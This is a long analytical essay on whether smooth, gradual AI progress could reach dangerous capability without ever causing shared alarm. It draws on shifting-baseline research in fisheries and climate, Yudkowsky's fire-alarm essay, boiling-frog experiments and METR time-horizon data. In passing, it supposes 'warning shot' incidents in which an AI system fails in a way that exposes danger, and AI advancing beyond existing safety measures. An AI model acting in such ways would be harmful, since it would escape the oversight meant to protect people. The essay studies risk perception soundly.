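# Shifting Baselines and Habituation to Risk During Gradual AI Progress

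## The argument that gradual AI progress may never cause alarm

Artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly improved in steps, each new system somewhat more capable than the last. Some writers on AI risk worry that the public, governments and AI companies may come to see each step as normal, and so reach a dangerous level of capability without ever having felt alarmed. The worry draws on two ideas from other fields. Shifting baseline syndrome, a term from fisheries science, is the gradual change in what people accept as normal because each cohort or each year starts from an already altered state. Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that a person or animal meets repeatedly without consequence.

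### Gradual and sharp takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is gradual if it takes years and sharp if it takes days to months. A takeoff that lasts years could still include a sudden jump, meaning a short-term increase in capability much larger than the recent trend predicts, and one that lasts a few months could happen without any single step standing out. The worry that progress may never cause alarm is about progress that is both slow and smooth.

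Many people who think about takeoff consider slow, smooth progress safer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the main reasons. A fast takeoff leaves society no time to work out a response, or to coordinate once the danger is clearer. A sudden jump in capabilities can take AI beyond what existing safety measures and rules can handle. Developers may also need to use one generation of systems to help make the next one safe, which works better when the two have similar capabilities. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* adds that a slow takeoff lets people study weaker systems before any system could threaten human survival, and that a small step from a system known to be safe is less likely to end in catastrophe, though it is still not safe. Studying weaker systems helps more if the dangers of a superhuman AI resemble those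 of, say, an AI with twice human ability.

Someone who worries that gradual AI progress may never cause alarm can accept most of this. Slow progress does give people more time, but the worry is that they will not use it.

### The steps of the argument

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. People judge danger by how far the present differs from a recent baseline, the past state with which they compare it.
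2. Gradual progress keeps that difference small at every moment.
3. Developers and governments will hold back together only after a shared moment of alarm.
4. So gradual progress may bring AI to a dangerous level without such a moment, and without collective restraint.
5. A sudden jump would supply the missing alarm.
6. People could survive some of the jumps that are large enough to do so.

The first four steps contain the whole worry. The last two make it a reason to think that a bumpier path might be safer than a smooth one, which is a much more contentious claim.

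Whether people judge by a recent baseline can be measured. Fisheries scientists have compared what older and younger fishers remember, climate researchers have studied how quickly unusual weather stops seeming unusual, and psychologists have tested what repeated exposure does to judgments of risk.

The claim that people will see only small differences depends on their baseline being recent. Suppose some measure of AI ability rises by 10% every month. Someone who compares each month with the last sees a rise of only 10%. Someone who compares the present with a year ago sees the measure roughly triple (1.1 to the twelfth power is about 3.1), and someone who compares it with two years ago sees an almost tenfold rise. Gradual progress therefore hides a change only if people update their baselines about as fast as the technology improves. If baselines lag by a year or two, progress that is smooth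 on a chart can still shock people.

Another difficulty for this argument is that AI systems fail in separate incidents, even if their abilities improve smoothly. *Preparing for a warning shot* makes this point in favour of slow takeoff. A warning shot is an AI event, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act against a larger danger. Current systems are very competent in some domains and weak in others, so one of them might overestimate its own abilities and fail in a way that exposes the problem before it could do decisive harm. Stalls and uneven progress leave more room for such failures. If so, a gradual takeoff should produce more warnings than a sharp one, and the question becomes whether people would still treat the tenth incident of its kind as a warning. The benefits of AI would also be growing, and people might come to tolerate an accident that would horrify them today.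 The public and political response to AI since 2022 is the most direct evidence on this question.

The argument's third step, that restraint comes only after alarm, can be tested against history. Societies have faced other hazards that grew slowly, and if they controlled even one without a shock to prompt them, the third step is too strong. Such a case would be consistent with the weaker claim that alarm makes restraint more likely, but that claim supports a weaker conclusion. Developers might also hold back without public alarm if their own safety standards stayed the same while their systems improved, or if they had fixed in advance the level of capability at which they would stop. Studies of how organizations' standards drift provide evidence on the first possibility, and the record of AI companies' and regulators' thresholds provides evidence on the second.

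A sudden jump in AI capability could frighten people without getting them to coordinate, and past disasters show that a warning shot succeeds only under certain conditions. For the argument to hold, a jump large enough to make developers and governments act together must also be small enough for people to survive. Nothing guarantees that such a jump exists, because a large gain in capability over a very short time would both frighten people and make the system hard to control.

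### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

The argument's first two steps apply to AI what fisheries scientists had already noticed about fish stocks. The idea that AI in particular will arrive without an alarm comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was responding to people who wanted to postpone safety research until artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, looked closer.

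"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later variations, a student alone responded 75% of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded 10% of the time. People try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so everyone sees a room full of calm people. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but it ends the pluralistic ignorance because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else hears it, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving.

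Yudkowsky claims that there will be no fire alarm for AGI. There may be many signs that it is close, he argues, but experts will dispute every one until somebody has an actual AGI running. He bases this partly on history. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people who made these breakthroughs could not see them coming, people who knew less about the leading projects had little chance of doing so.

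The rest of his case concerns AI experts. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panellists for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He took this to mean that confident claims about AGI being distant were not based on any model of progress. He also cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented at two large machine-learning conferences. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. A random subset, asked instead about every task, gave a 50% chance within 44 years. This gap may be weaker evidence about the experts than he thought. Readers commenting on the essay pointed out that the first group had already estimated when several individual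 occupations would be automated, and may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent.

Another reader there described a case in which someone can be surprised without having made an error. Somebody rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The chance on each roll is 1 in 20, so the expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the 1 appears. If breakthroughs come like that, an expert can reasonably say "decades" right up to the end. This supports the claim that no alarm will sound, but it also means that calm experts are not by themselves evidence of habituation.

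Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on how fast AI improves. He considers a future in which many papers show machines solving one deep problem after another, and expects some researchers, even then, to say that they still do not know how to build AGI. He also gives a good deal of probability to a secret project that outsiders hardly notice before it succeeds. In both cases he expects no agreed warning sign, because people disagree about what the evidence means and fear looking foolish. His essay therefore supports the conclusion that AI may reach a dangerous level without causing shared alarm, but for different reasons than the shifting baselines argument.

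He rejects the argument's view that a shock would help. He proposes a "law of continued failure", using the example of a country where nine-digit numbers serve as the passwords to people's bank accounts. Such a country, he says, will not correct course after thieves expose a hundred million passwords, because a country able to do that would never have set up the system. By the same reasoning, institutions that ignore AI risk now would handle a sudden jump badly. Anyone who hopes that a jump would bring coordination therefore needs evidence from another source.

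*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer page, lists feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI systems have since managed all of these, and most people did not conclude that AGI was about to arrive. This is consistent with the essay's prediction. It could also be because the early feats turned out to need much less general ability than people had supposed, as Yudkowsky himself says of chess, so that people were sometimes right to ignore them.

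The most useful objection to Yudkowsky's essay came from a reader who observed that people leave a building when a bell rings because schools have drilled them to since childhood. On this view, a society could pick a fairly arbitrary milestone and train itself to act when AI reaches it. The milestone would not have to prove that AGI was near, just as a bell does not have to prove that there is a fire. The essay shows at most that no alarm will appear by itself.

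### The boiling frog

People who fear gradual change often tell the story of a frog that leaps out of boiling water but stays in a slowly heated pot until it cooks. Writers have applied the story to the Cold War, climate change and civil liberties. Nineteenth-century physiologists performed the experiment, with mixed results.

In 1869 Friedrich Goltz, a German physiologist looking for the location of the soul, heated a normal frog and a frog without a brain. The normal frog tried to escape once the water reached 25 °C, while the brainless one stayed in the water throughout. Grist's *Turns out humans are not like slowly boiling frogs* quotes an 1873 account that the normal frog struggled in vain to get out and died at 42 °C. Heinzmann in 1872 and Carl Fratscher in 1875 heated their frogs much more slowly and reported that normal frogs stayed where they were.

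| Experiment | Water temperature | Average heating per minute | What the normal frog did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goltz, 1869 | 17.5 to 56 °C in about 10 minutes | 3.9 °C | Tried to escape from 25 °C |
| Heinzmann, 1872 | about 21 to 37.5 °C in 90 minutes | 0.18 °C | Stayed |
| Fratscher, 1875, first frog | 20 to 38 °C in 136 minutes | 0.13 °C | Stayed, then stopped breathing |
| Fratscher, 1875, second frog | 20.3 to 36.5 °C in 139 minutes | 0.12 °C | Stayed, then stopped breathing |
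| Fratscher, 1875, third frog, under a larger flame | 26 to 29 °C in 5 minutes | 0.6 °C | Became agitated and tried to escape |

William Thompson Sedgwick reviewed the conflict in 1888 and attributed it to the rate of heating. He concluded that even a normal frog makes no reflex movement if the water warms slowly enough, but that it does respond at faster rates, including some that could fairly be called gradual. Fratscher's third frog supports his conclusion, since it sat through half an hour of slower warming before the larger flame disturbed it.

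The version that later writers copied comes from Edward Wheeler Scripture's *The New Psychology* (1897). He wrote that a live frog "can actually be boiled without a movement", and cited a case in which the temperature rose by 0.002 °C a second and the experimenter found the frog dead after two and a half hours. At that rate, the water warmed by 18 °C over the 9,000 seconds. If it started at 20 °C, it reached 38 °C, which is well below boiling and about where Fratscher's first frog ended. Some later copies give the rate as 0.0002 °C a second instead of the 0.002 in Scripture's book, but a rise of only 1.8 °C would make the frog's death very hard to explain.

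Modern biologists reject the story. Douglas Melton of Harvard said in 1995 that a frog in cold water will jump out before it gets hot, and that a frog dropped into boiling water will die. Victor Hutchison, a zoologist at the University of Oklahoma, called the legend "entirely incorrect" in 2002. He described tests in which frogs grew increasingly active as the water warmed by about 1 °C a minute, then jumped out if they could. That rate is about eight times Fratscher's, so the tests do not contradict his result. Physiologists in São Paulo later came closer to the old conditions by warming bullfrogs in a dry container at 0.17 to 0.87 °C a minute, the slowest of which is about Heinzmann's rate. All fifteen well-hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, but eight of fifteen severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died. *Heat-Induced Hatching*, a 2025 paper on treefrog embryos,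 cites the same work as finding that the warming rate did not affect the temperature at which hydrated young bullfrogs chose to leave. However, the bullfrogs were warmed in air rather than water, and none of these tests went as slowly as Fratscher's. A healthy frog leaves at any ordinary rate of warming, but what it does at the slowest rates remains somewhat unclear.

Whether frogs stay in slowly heated water hardly matters to the argument about AI, because their behavior doesn't show whether people would notice gradual change. Even the frogs that stayed may have noticed the heat. Heinzmann wrote that above a certain temperature the animal seemed to fall into a sleep-like state, and in one of his trials a frog moved the front of its body after its hind legs had gone rigid. Unlike frogs, people keep temperature records, which can reveal a gradual change. They also look to others to judge whether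 to worry, which can lead them to ignore danger when others seem calm, as Latané and Darley found in their smoky room experiment.

Scripture only called the human case an interesting question, and the one human experiment he reports beside the frogs does not fit the story well. Thirteen people rested a finger under a 5-gram weight while the pressure rose, and signalled when they were sure it had increased. At the slowest rate they noticed after an extra 3.2 grams, and at the fastest only after 12.1, no doubt partly because the pressure kept rising while they reacted. He inferred that at still slower rates the pressure might rise indefinitely without anyone feeling it, but he had not measured this. Pressure on a fingertip over some seconds is also very different from danger that grows over years, so the argument about AI has to rest on studies of people who lived through changes of that kind.

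## Shifting baselines: how each generation takes its starting point as normal

The term "shifting baseline syndrome" comes from Daniel Pauly's *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), a one-page essay about his fellow fisheries scientists. He argued that each generation of them takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as the baseline and judges later losses against it. The stocks have shrunk further by the time the next generation starts work, and that generation takes the smaller stocks as its baseline.

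Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 30% over every working lifetime. The first scientist to track it sees it fall from 100 to 70, her successor from 70 to 49, and the scientist after that from 49 to about 34. Each reports a loss of 30%, which may seem tolerable, but by the end of the third career about two thirds of the fish have gone. The later scientists miss the full decline because they started counting too late, not because they forgot or mismeasured anything.

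### Generational and personal amnesia

Pauly was giving his view of a profession without survey data, so other researchers had to test whether people really behave this way. They now distinguish two kinds of forgetting. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the earlier conditions forget them and come to believe that things were always as they are now. Generational amnesia requires new people to arrive, whereas personal amnesia can affect someone within a few years.

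Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, set two conditions for showing either generational or personal amnesia. The environment must have changed, and the changes people report must agree with independent data. Once both are met, researchers can compare people's accounts. If older or more experienced people describe the earlier state and younger ones do not, that points to generational amnesia. If people old enough to have seen the earlier state say it was just like the present, that points to personal amnesia.

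These conditions help to rule out other mistakes. A man who recalls huge flocks of birds that never existed has a memory illusion, and his grandson's lower estimate may be the right one. Someone else may never have noticed the birds disappearing, which psychologists call change blindness, and so has nothing to forget. An interviewer without bird counts cannot tell these people apart. *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge from one generation*, Imperial College London's announcement of the 2009 paper, warned that time can warp individual and collective memories, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

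### Bluefish in Arraial do Cabo

A study of Arraial do Cabo, a Brazilian fishing community of about 20,000 people, comes close to meeting both conditions. For *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* (2014), Bender, Machado and colleagues interviewed 214 fishers in 2007 and 2008 and compared their answers with landing records and divers' counts of fish. They asked each fisher for the best bluefish catch he could remember and the year he made it. The best catches line fishers remembered were about 1,200 kg in the 1960s and 970 kg in the 1980s, and by the time of the interviews 370 kg counted as a great catch. The landing records also showed a decline.

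The researchers then asked the fishers which species people had overfished. The answers depended heavily on experience.

| Fishing method | Species named by beginners (mean) | By intermediate fishers | By experienced fishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2.0 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Beach seine (a net that encircles passing schools) | 2.3 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Spearfishing | 1.4 | 5.8 | 8.9 |

Bender and colleagues classed line and seine fishers as beginners if they had fished for less than 16 years and as experienced if they had fished for more than 30. Spearfishing is newer in Brazil, so they set those cutoffs at 8 and 15 years for spearfishers. The gap between beginners and experienced fishers is about as wide among spearfishers as in the other groups, so a large difference can develop in much less than a generation.

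Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The landing records cover only 1992 to 2008, so the catches of the 1960s are known only from memory. Asking for a single best catch also favors the veterans, who have fished on many more days, and this probably exaggerates the decline somewhat. Of the 214 fishers, 177 said that the fish they caught had become less abundant, so at least 33 of the 70 beginners must have known about the decline, even if the other 37 fishers were all beginners. Someone who knows about a decline but not how far it has gone is less mistaken than someone who doesn't know it has happened, and could still be alarmed.

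### The evidence across 73 studies

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed the quantitative research on this question up to March 2023. They found 73 studies, covering 30 countries, that compared the environmental baselines of people who differed in age or years of experience. Four studies measured two things each, which gave 77 measures.

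The studies were too different to pool, so Soga and Gaston used vote counting, recording for each measure only whether older or younger people held the higher baseline. A higher baseline meant remembering a healthier environment or reporting more deterioration. Where one measure contained several results, they assigned it a direction only if more than 70% of the results agreed. Thirteen measures had no clear direction. Of the other 64, older people held the higher baseline in 55 (85.9%, 95% confidence interval 75.0% to 93.4%). If age made no difference, either direction would be equally likely, and a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand times.

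| Subject | Measures | Older people hold the higher baseline | Unclear or conflicting | Younger people hold the higher baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Depletion of natural resources | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Biodiversity loss | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 13 | 9 |

The pattern was strongest for natural resources, mostly fish, where it appeared in 22 of the 23 measures with a clear direction. For climate change, it appeared in 24 of 31 such measures. Excluding unclear results is standard for this kind of test, but it makes the pattern look more common. With those results included, the pattern appeared in 71% of all measures and 57% of those for climate change.

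Soga and Gaston offer several reasons why fisheries might differ from climate. Marine fish have declined sharply, and farmers in poorer countries may notice changes in the weather at any age because their harvests depend on it. Publication bias may also contribute to the difference, since fisheries researchers often set out to find differences by age, and those who found none may not have published. If so, the climate figure may be closer to what we should expect in a new field.

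A vote count cannot give the size of the effect, and it gives a small, poor study the same weight as a large, careful one. Where researchers measured the size, it varied widely. In an Alaskan study, the share of people who thought water had become worse and scarcer was over 70% lower in the younger generations than in the older ones. In Italy, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did. Other studies found almost no difference. Soga and Gaston gave the studies an average quality rating of 2.0 out of 5. Only about 16% of the studies justified their sample size, and none compared respondents with non-respondents.

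The samples were narrow too. Sixty of the 77 measures came from people in primary industries, mostly fishers and farmers, whose income depends on what they were describing. Evidence about the wider public is more limited. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, for example, used large online questionnaires about ten British bird species and found signs of the syndrome.

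Soga and Gaston could not work out how often older people had misremembered, because few of the studies had detailed records of past conditions. They think this mattered little, since almost all of the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. That is a good reason to doubt that older people imagined the decline, but they could still have exaggerated it.

Another weakness is that researchers asked people what they considered normal or healthy in some studies, but how much things had changed in others. Soga and Gaston accept that questions about change are a less direct test of shifting baselines. A 25-year-old farmer who says the rains have changed little in his lifetime may be right, even though his answer differs from his grandfather's. His answer doesn't show that he believes the rains were always like this. The review also excluded studies that measured only support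 for environmental action, so it can't be used to judge whether people with lower baselines do less about the problem.

### When newcomers inherit the older baseline

Older people may also know more because they have had longer to learn. Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, raised this point after reviewing 84 studies of what people of different ages know about local plants. They found some evidence of shifting baselines in 54% of the studies, but their test was lenient. A study counted if younger people knew less and either the researchers or the villagers mentioned, often only as an anecdote, that plants were becoming scarcer.

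*Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) examines both knowledge of plants and beliefs about their decline in two communities in northeastern Brazil. One community is beside a degraded forest, and the other is beside a forest that a sugar company guards against fire and logging. The researchers asked residents to list the woody medicinal plants they knew, then asked whether ten common ones had become more or less available since the person's childhood or first contact with the plant. In both communities, some of the older groups listed more plants than some of the younger ones, but answers about availability did not differ detectably by age.

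Residents said the guarded forest had changed little in recent decades, so young and old had little to disagree about there. The degraded forest is a better test of shifting baselines. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that older residents there may have passed on their knowledge to younger ones, and point out that the plants also grow in small orchards near people's homes, which would keep them familiar whatever happened to the forest. Only 85 people answered the question about availability there, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between age groups.

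Shared knowledge may have a similar effect among professionals. For *Historical baselines of coral cover*, scientists and other ocean users estimated how much of the world's reefs living coral once covered. The average answer was 59%, and the average among professional scientists was 58%. The paper reports no evidence of shifting baseline syndrome among them. People who read the same research may end up with the same baseline regardless of when they entered the field. That baseline could still be too low, since few people counted coral before the industrial era.

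### From human generations to AI cohorts

New researchers, users and officials come to AI every year rather than once in a human generation, and each could take that year's systems as normal. When the field grows fast, newcomers also make up a large share of it. If the number of people working on AI policy doubled every two years and nobody left, half of them at any moment would have less than two years' experience, and three quarters less than four.

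No published study appears to have tested whether people who entered AI at different times differ in this way. A suitable study would ask people who entered the field in, say, 2018, 2022 and 2026 what the systems of 2020 could do, and compare their answers with the facts. Opinion polls that break down worry about AI by age do not test this, because people with the same baseline can worry to very different degrees. The claim that newcomers to AI have shifted baselines therefore rests on an analogy with fishers and farmers, and deserves less confidence than the claim about those groups.

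The test would at least be easier to run than the environmental ones. Researchers can no longer count the bluefish of 1960, but they have the test scores, papers and recorded outputs of older AI systems, and some of those systems still run. An interviewer could ask a newcomer to predict how an old model would handle a task, then give the model the task. This would meet both conditions set by Papworth and colleagues, and it would also identify veterans who remember the old systems as worse than they were.

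Good records should make shifting baselines less likely in AI, but only if people use them. Records of the condition of the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, go back to the early nineteenth century. Whitehead and Hare (2025) recount in *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* that in 2012 the British government's conservation advisers nevertheless set the area's restoration goals from the previous ten years of data, taking an already depleted sea as the standard. An official who compares each new AI model only with the one before it, even though older results are easy to find, would make the same mistake.

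Daily contact with a changing system may not do much to help people notice the change either. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, studied a new district of Harbin in northeastern China, where the environment had declined and then partly recovered. The number of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020. The researchers interviewed 42 people, surveyed another 1,018 online and checked their answers against measurements. People who relied on television and other media tended to have less accurate perceptions, but in most cases direct contact with nature did not improve understanding. People who were more interested in local nature, or who spent longer on each visit, did tend to have a better understanding. By analogy, someone who uses an AI model every day to write emails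 might have little idea how much more it can do than its predecessors.

Gao and colleagues' case also matters because almost all of the evidence on shifting baselines concerns things that got worse, while AI systems are getting more capable. A shifted baseline would lead newcomers to underestimate how much ability AI has gained, much as young fishers underestimate how many fish the sea has lost. Soga and Gaston think that baselines could also shift upward when conditions improve, but their review contained few such cases, and they could not tell whether these are rare or researchers had seldom looked for them.

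The speed of AI progress is the main difficulty in applying Pauly's account to AI. In that account, scientists keep their first baseline for their whole career. They miss how much has changed because most of the change happened before they arrived and the part they see is modest. AI changes too fast for an old baseline to hide much, so with generational amnesia, someone who joined the field three years ago and kept their first baseline would be more alarmed than a colleague who had updated theirs. Most people who worked on AI ten years ago are also still in mid-career and can tell newcomers what it was like, whereas the fishers who knew the richest seas are mostly old or dead.

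Generational amnesia could help explain why a new official finds present-day AI unremarkable, but it cannot explain calm among people who have watched the last several years of progress. Explaining their calm requires something closer to personal amnesia, in which people who saw the older systems come to treat the latest ones as normal within a year or two. The environmental studies offer little guidance on whether this happens. Every study in Soga and Gaston's review compared people of different ages at a single point in time, rather than following the same people to see whether their baselines moved.

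## How quickly people's sense of normal catches up with change

Weather can be used to measure how long people take to treat a new state as normal, because it has changed by different amounts in different places and people talk about it all the time. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used Twitter posts to estimate that Americans judge whether weather is unusual by comparing it with the weather roughly two to eight years earlier.

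### Measuring surprise with tweets

The researchers collected 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million users posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They classed a tweet as about the weather if it contained a word from a fixed list, and tested this method by checking 6,000 tweets by hand. They counted the weather tweets in each county each week. For each county and week of the year, they also calculated a reference temperature, the average for that week from 1981 to 1990. A week's anomaly is the difference between its temperature and that reference.

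Their method depends on the country having warmed unevenly. Suppose the third week of March averaged 10 °C in two counties in the 1980s and reaches 13 °C in both this year. In the first county it has been about 13 °C for several years, while in the second it had stayed near 10 °C until now. People in both counties should tweet about the weather equally if they compare it with the distant past, but people in the second should tweet more if they compare it with recent years.

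Moore and colleagues tested this with a distributed-lag regression, which separately estimates each past year's effect on a present response. They related the logarithm of the number of weather tweets to the county's current anomaly and its anomalies over the previous 15 years. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, lasting differences between counties, the seasons in each state, and nationwide changes from year to year.

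In the coldest quarter of the data, where the reference temperature was below 13.6 °C, people commented more on the weather when a week was 3 °C colder than the reference. After more than five years of such cold, they no longer did. In hot and humid weeks, with a reference above 28.3 °C, the extra comments about heat faded even faster, but these estimates are less precise. When less humid places were included, the initial response to heat was smaller and the margins of error were large, so the finding for cold weather is more reliable.

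The regression also shows which past years people used as their baseline. Moore and colleagues treated a year as part of the baseline if unusual weather in that year made the same weather less remarkable now. The resulting baseline was a weighted average of temperatures from two to eight years earlier, with the most weight on those from two to four years back. This baseline moves too fast to be the result of generational amnesia.

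### Getting used to the weather without adapting to it

People might stop commenting on extreme weather because they have adapted to it. They may have bought air conditioners or warmer coats, which partly solve the problem, so the weather no longer bothers them. They might also stop because of normalization, which means they have come to expect the weather even though it is as unpleasant as before. A count of weather tweets would look the same in both cases.

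To separate them, Moore and colleagues measured how positive or negative the language was in tweets that did not mention the weather. Very cold weeks and very hot, humid weeks made people's tweets more negative. If people had adapted, this effect should have shrunk as they commented less on the weather. Instead, the same anomalies still lowered people's mood after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped finding them remarkable. Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, although the weather evidently still bothered people.

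Mood is only one measure of harm, and the study would not have detected a fall in heat deaths if tweets had stayed just as gloomy. The distinction is still useful for AI, because people who have stopped talking about a risk may have protected themselves from it or may only have grown used to it. Finding out which has happened requires measuring the harm separately from how much people talk about it.

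The study has other limits. The tweets cover less than three years, so the long histories of exposure come from temperature records rather than from following individuals, and some users had presumably moved to their county recently. People who stop remarking on warm winters may still remember that winters used to be colder, so the result is not direct evidence of the personal amnesia that conservation researchers look for.

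Tweets also don't measure belief in climate change or support for policy. Moore and colleagues ran a simple additional regression, in which belief in climate change was related to how a county's temperatures compared with the moving baseline, even after controlling for the county's warming since the 1980s. They treat this as a first look at the question, and they did not test support for policy. They also studied only average temperatures, and suggest that people may be slower to normalize storms, floods and wildfires.

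### The lagging-baseline model

Moore and colleagues then applied their moving baseline to 40 climate simulations of the 21st century under a high-emissions scenario. The United States becomes much hotter than it was in 1981–2010, but under the moving baseline the average year is only slightly warmer than people expect, and 26% of years are cooler than expected.

A short calculation explains how so much warming can produce so little surprise. Suppose a quantity rises by r each year, and people compare its present value with its value L years ago. The difference they feel is then

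felt difference = r × L.

If people use an average of several past years, L is the average age of those years, weighted by how much each one counts. If a place warms by 0.05 °C a year and its residents' baseline is four years old, they feel a difference of 0.2 °C. Eighty years later the place is 4 °C warmer, and they still feel a difference of 0.2 °C. The formula does not include the total change, so that change can grow without limit while people feel the same difference they felt at the start.

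A constant difference is harder to notice when the quantity already varies a lot. Without warming, about half of all years would be cooler than expected. In the simulations, only 26% are, which corresponds to a felt difference of about 0.64 standard deviations of the ordinary variation if yearly temperatures follow a bell curve. People would therefore learn little from a single year, but somebody who kept count over a run of years would find that about three in four were warmer than expected. However, this calculation uses annual averages for the whole country. The weather in one county in one week varies far more, so the trend would be harder to notice from daily life.

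The formula changes if the rise is not steady. A sudden jump of size J raises the felt difference to r × L + J, and the extra J fades as the baseline catches up. With a baseline like the one in the Twitter study, people would feel the whole jump for about two years, then less of it each year until it disappeared after eight. If r instead doubles and stays at its new level, the felt difference also doubles once the faster rise has lasted as long as the lag, and this increase does not fade.

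### Applying the model to AI

Applying the model to AI requires a measure of capability that has risen fairly steadily. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the AI model is predicted to complete at a given success rate. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 50% horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

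The horizon grows exponentially, so progress is naturally measured in doublings. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole series, which begins in 2019, and at 130.8 days, or a little over four months, for models since 2023. In November, METR's researchers published an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an account in MIT Technology Review, gives the original plot's doubling time as four months.

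Nobody has measured how old people's baselines for AI are, so the following table is an illustration. For different lags, it shows how many times longer AI's current time horizon would be than the one a person has in mind.

| Doubling time | Baseline 3 months old | 6 months old | 1 year old | 2 years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (all models since 2019) | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 13 times |
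| 130.8 days (models since 2023) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |

With a doubling every four months, someone whose baseline is a year old feels three doublings, or an eightfold difference. Someone whose baseline is six months old feels one and a half doublings, or about a 2.8-fold difference. If people adjusted to AI as slowly as Americans adjusted to the weather, their baseline would be about four years old, and they would feel twelve doublings, or about a 4,000-fold difference. To keep the felt difference below 1.5-fold, they would have to update their baseline within about ten weeks.

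These results depend on the doubling time, not on any particular model's horizon, and the doubling time is the more robust of the two. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% change in a four-month doubling time would put the felt difference after a year between 6.6 and 10 times. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that might matter more.

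Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was within the 2-to-30-minute range, and the rise since then has been above it, so the table probably understates how much progress has sped up since 2023 and 2024.

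Progress may also be accelerating. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and estimated that scores on a broad index of its models' abilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In the lagging-baseline model, a 1.9-fold increase in r would raise a felt difference of two doublings (fourfold) to 3.8 doublings (about fourteenfold). The public would not feel all of this at once, because some of the models behind the estimate are unreleased.

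### Why the climate mechanism fits AI poorly

Americans can fail to notice warming because the change over a few years is smaller than the ordinary variation in the weather. For people to miss AI progress in the same way, something would have to vary enough to hide an eightfold difference.

Uncertainty in the measurements can hide the difference between one model and the next. Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. An interval that wide can easily hide a single doubling. Uncertainty matters much less in comparisons over a longer period. Even the low end of 5 hours is 7.5 times the 40 minutes that METR estimated for o1 fourteen months earlier. The best available AI model also seldom gets worse, whereas cold years keep interrupting a warming trend.

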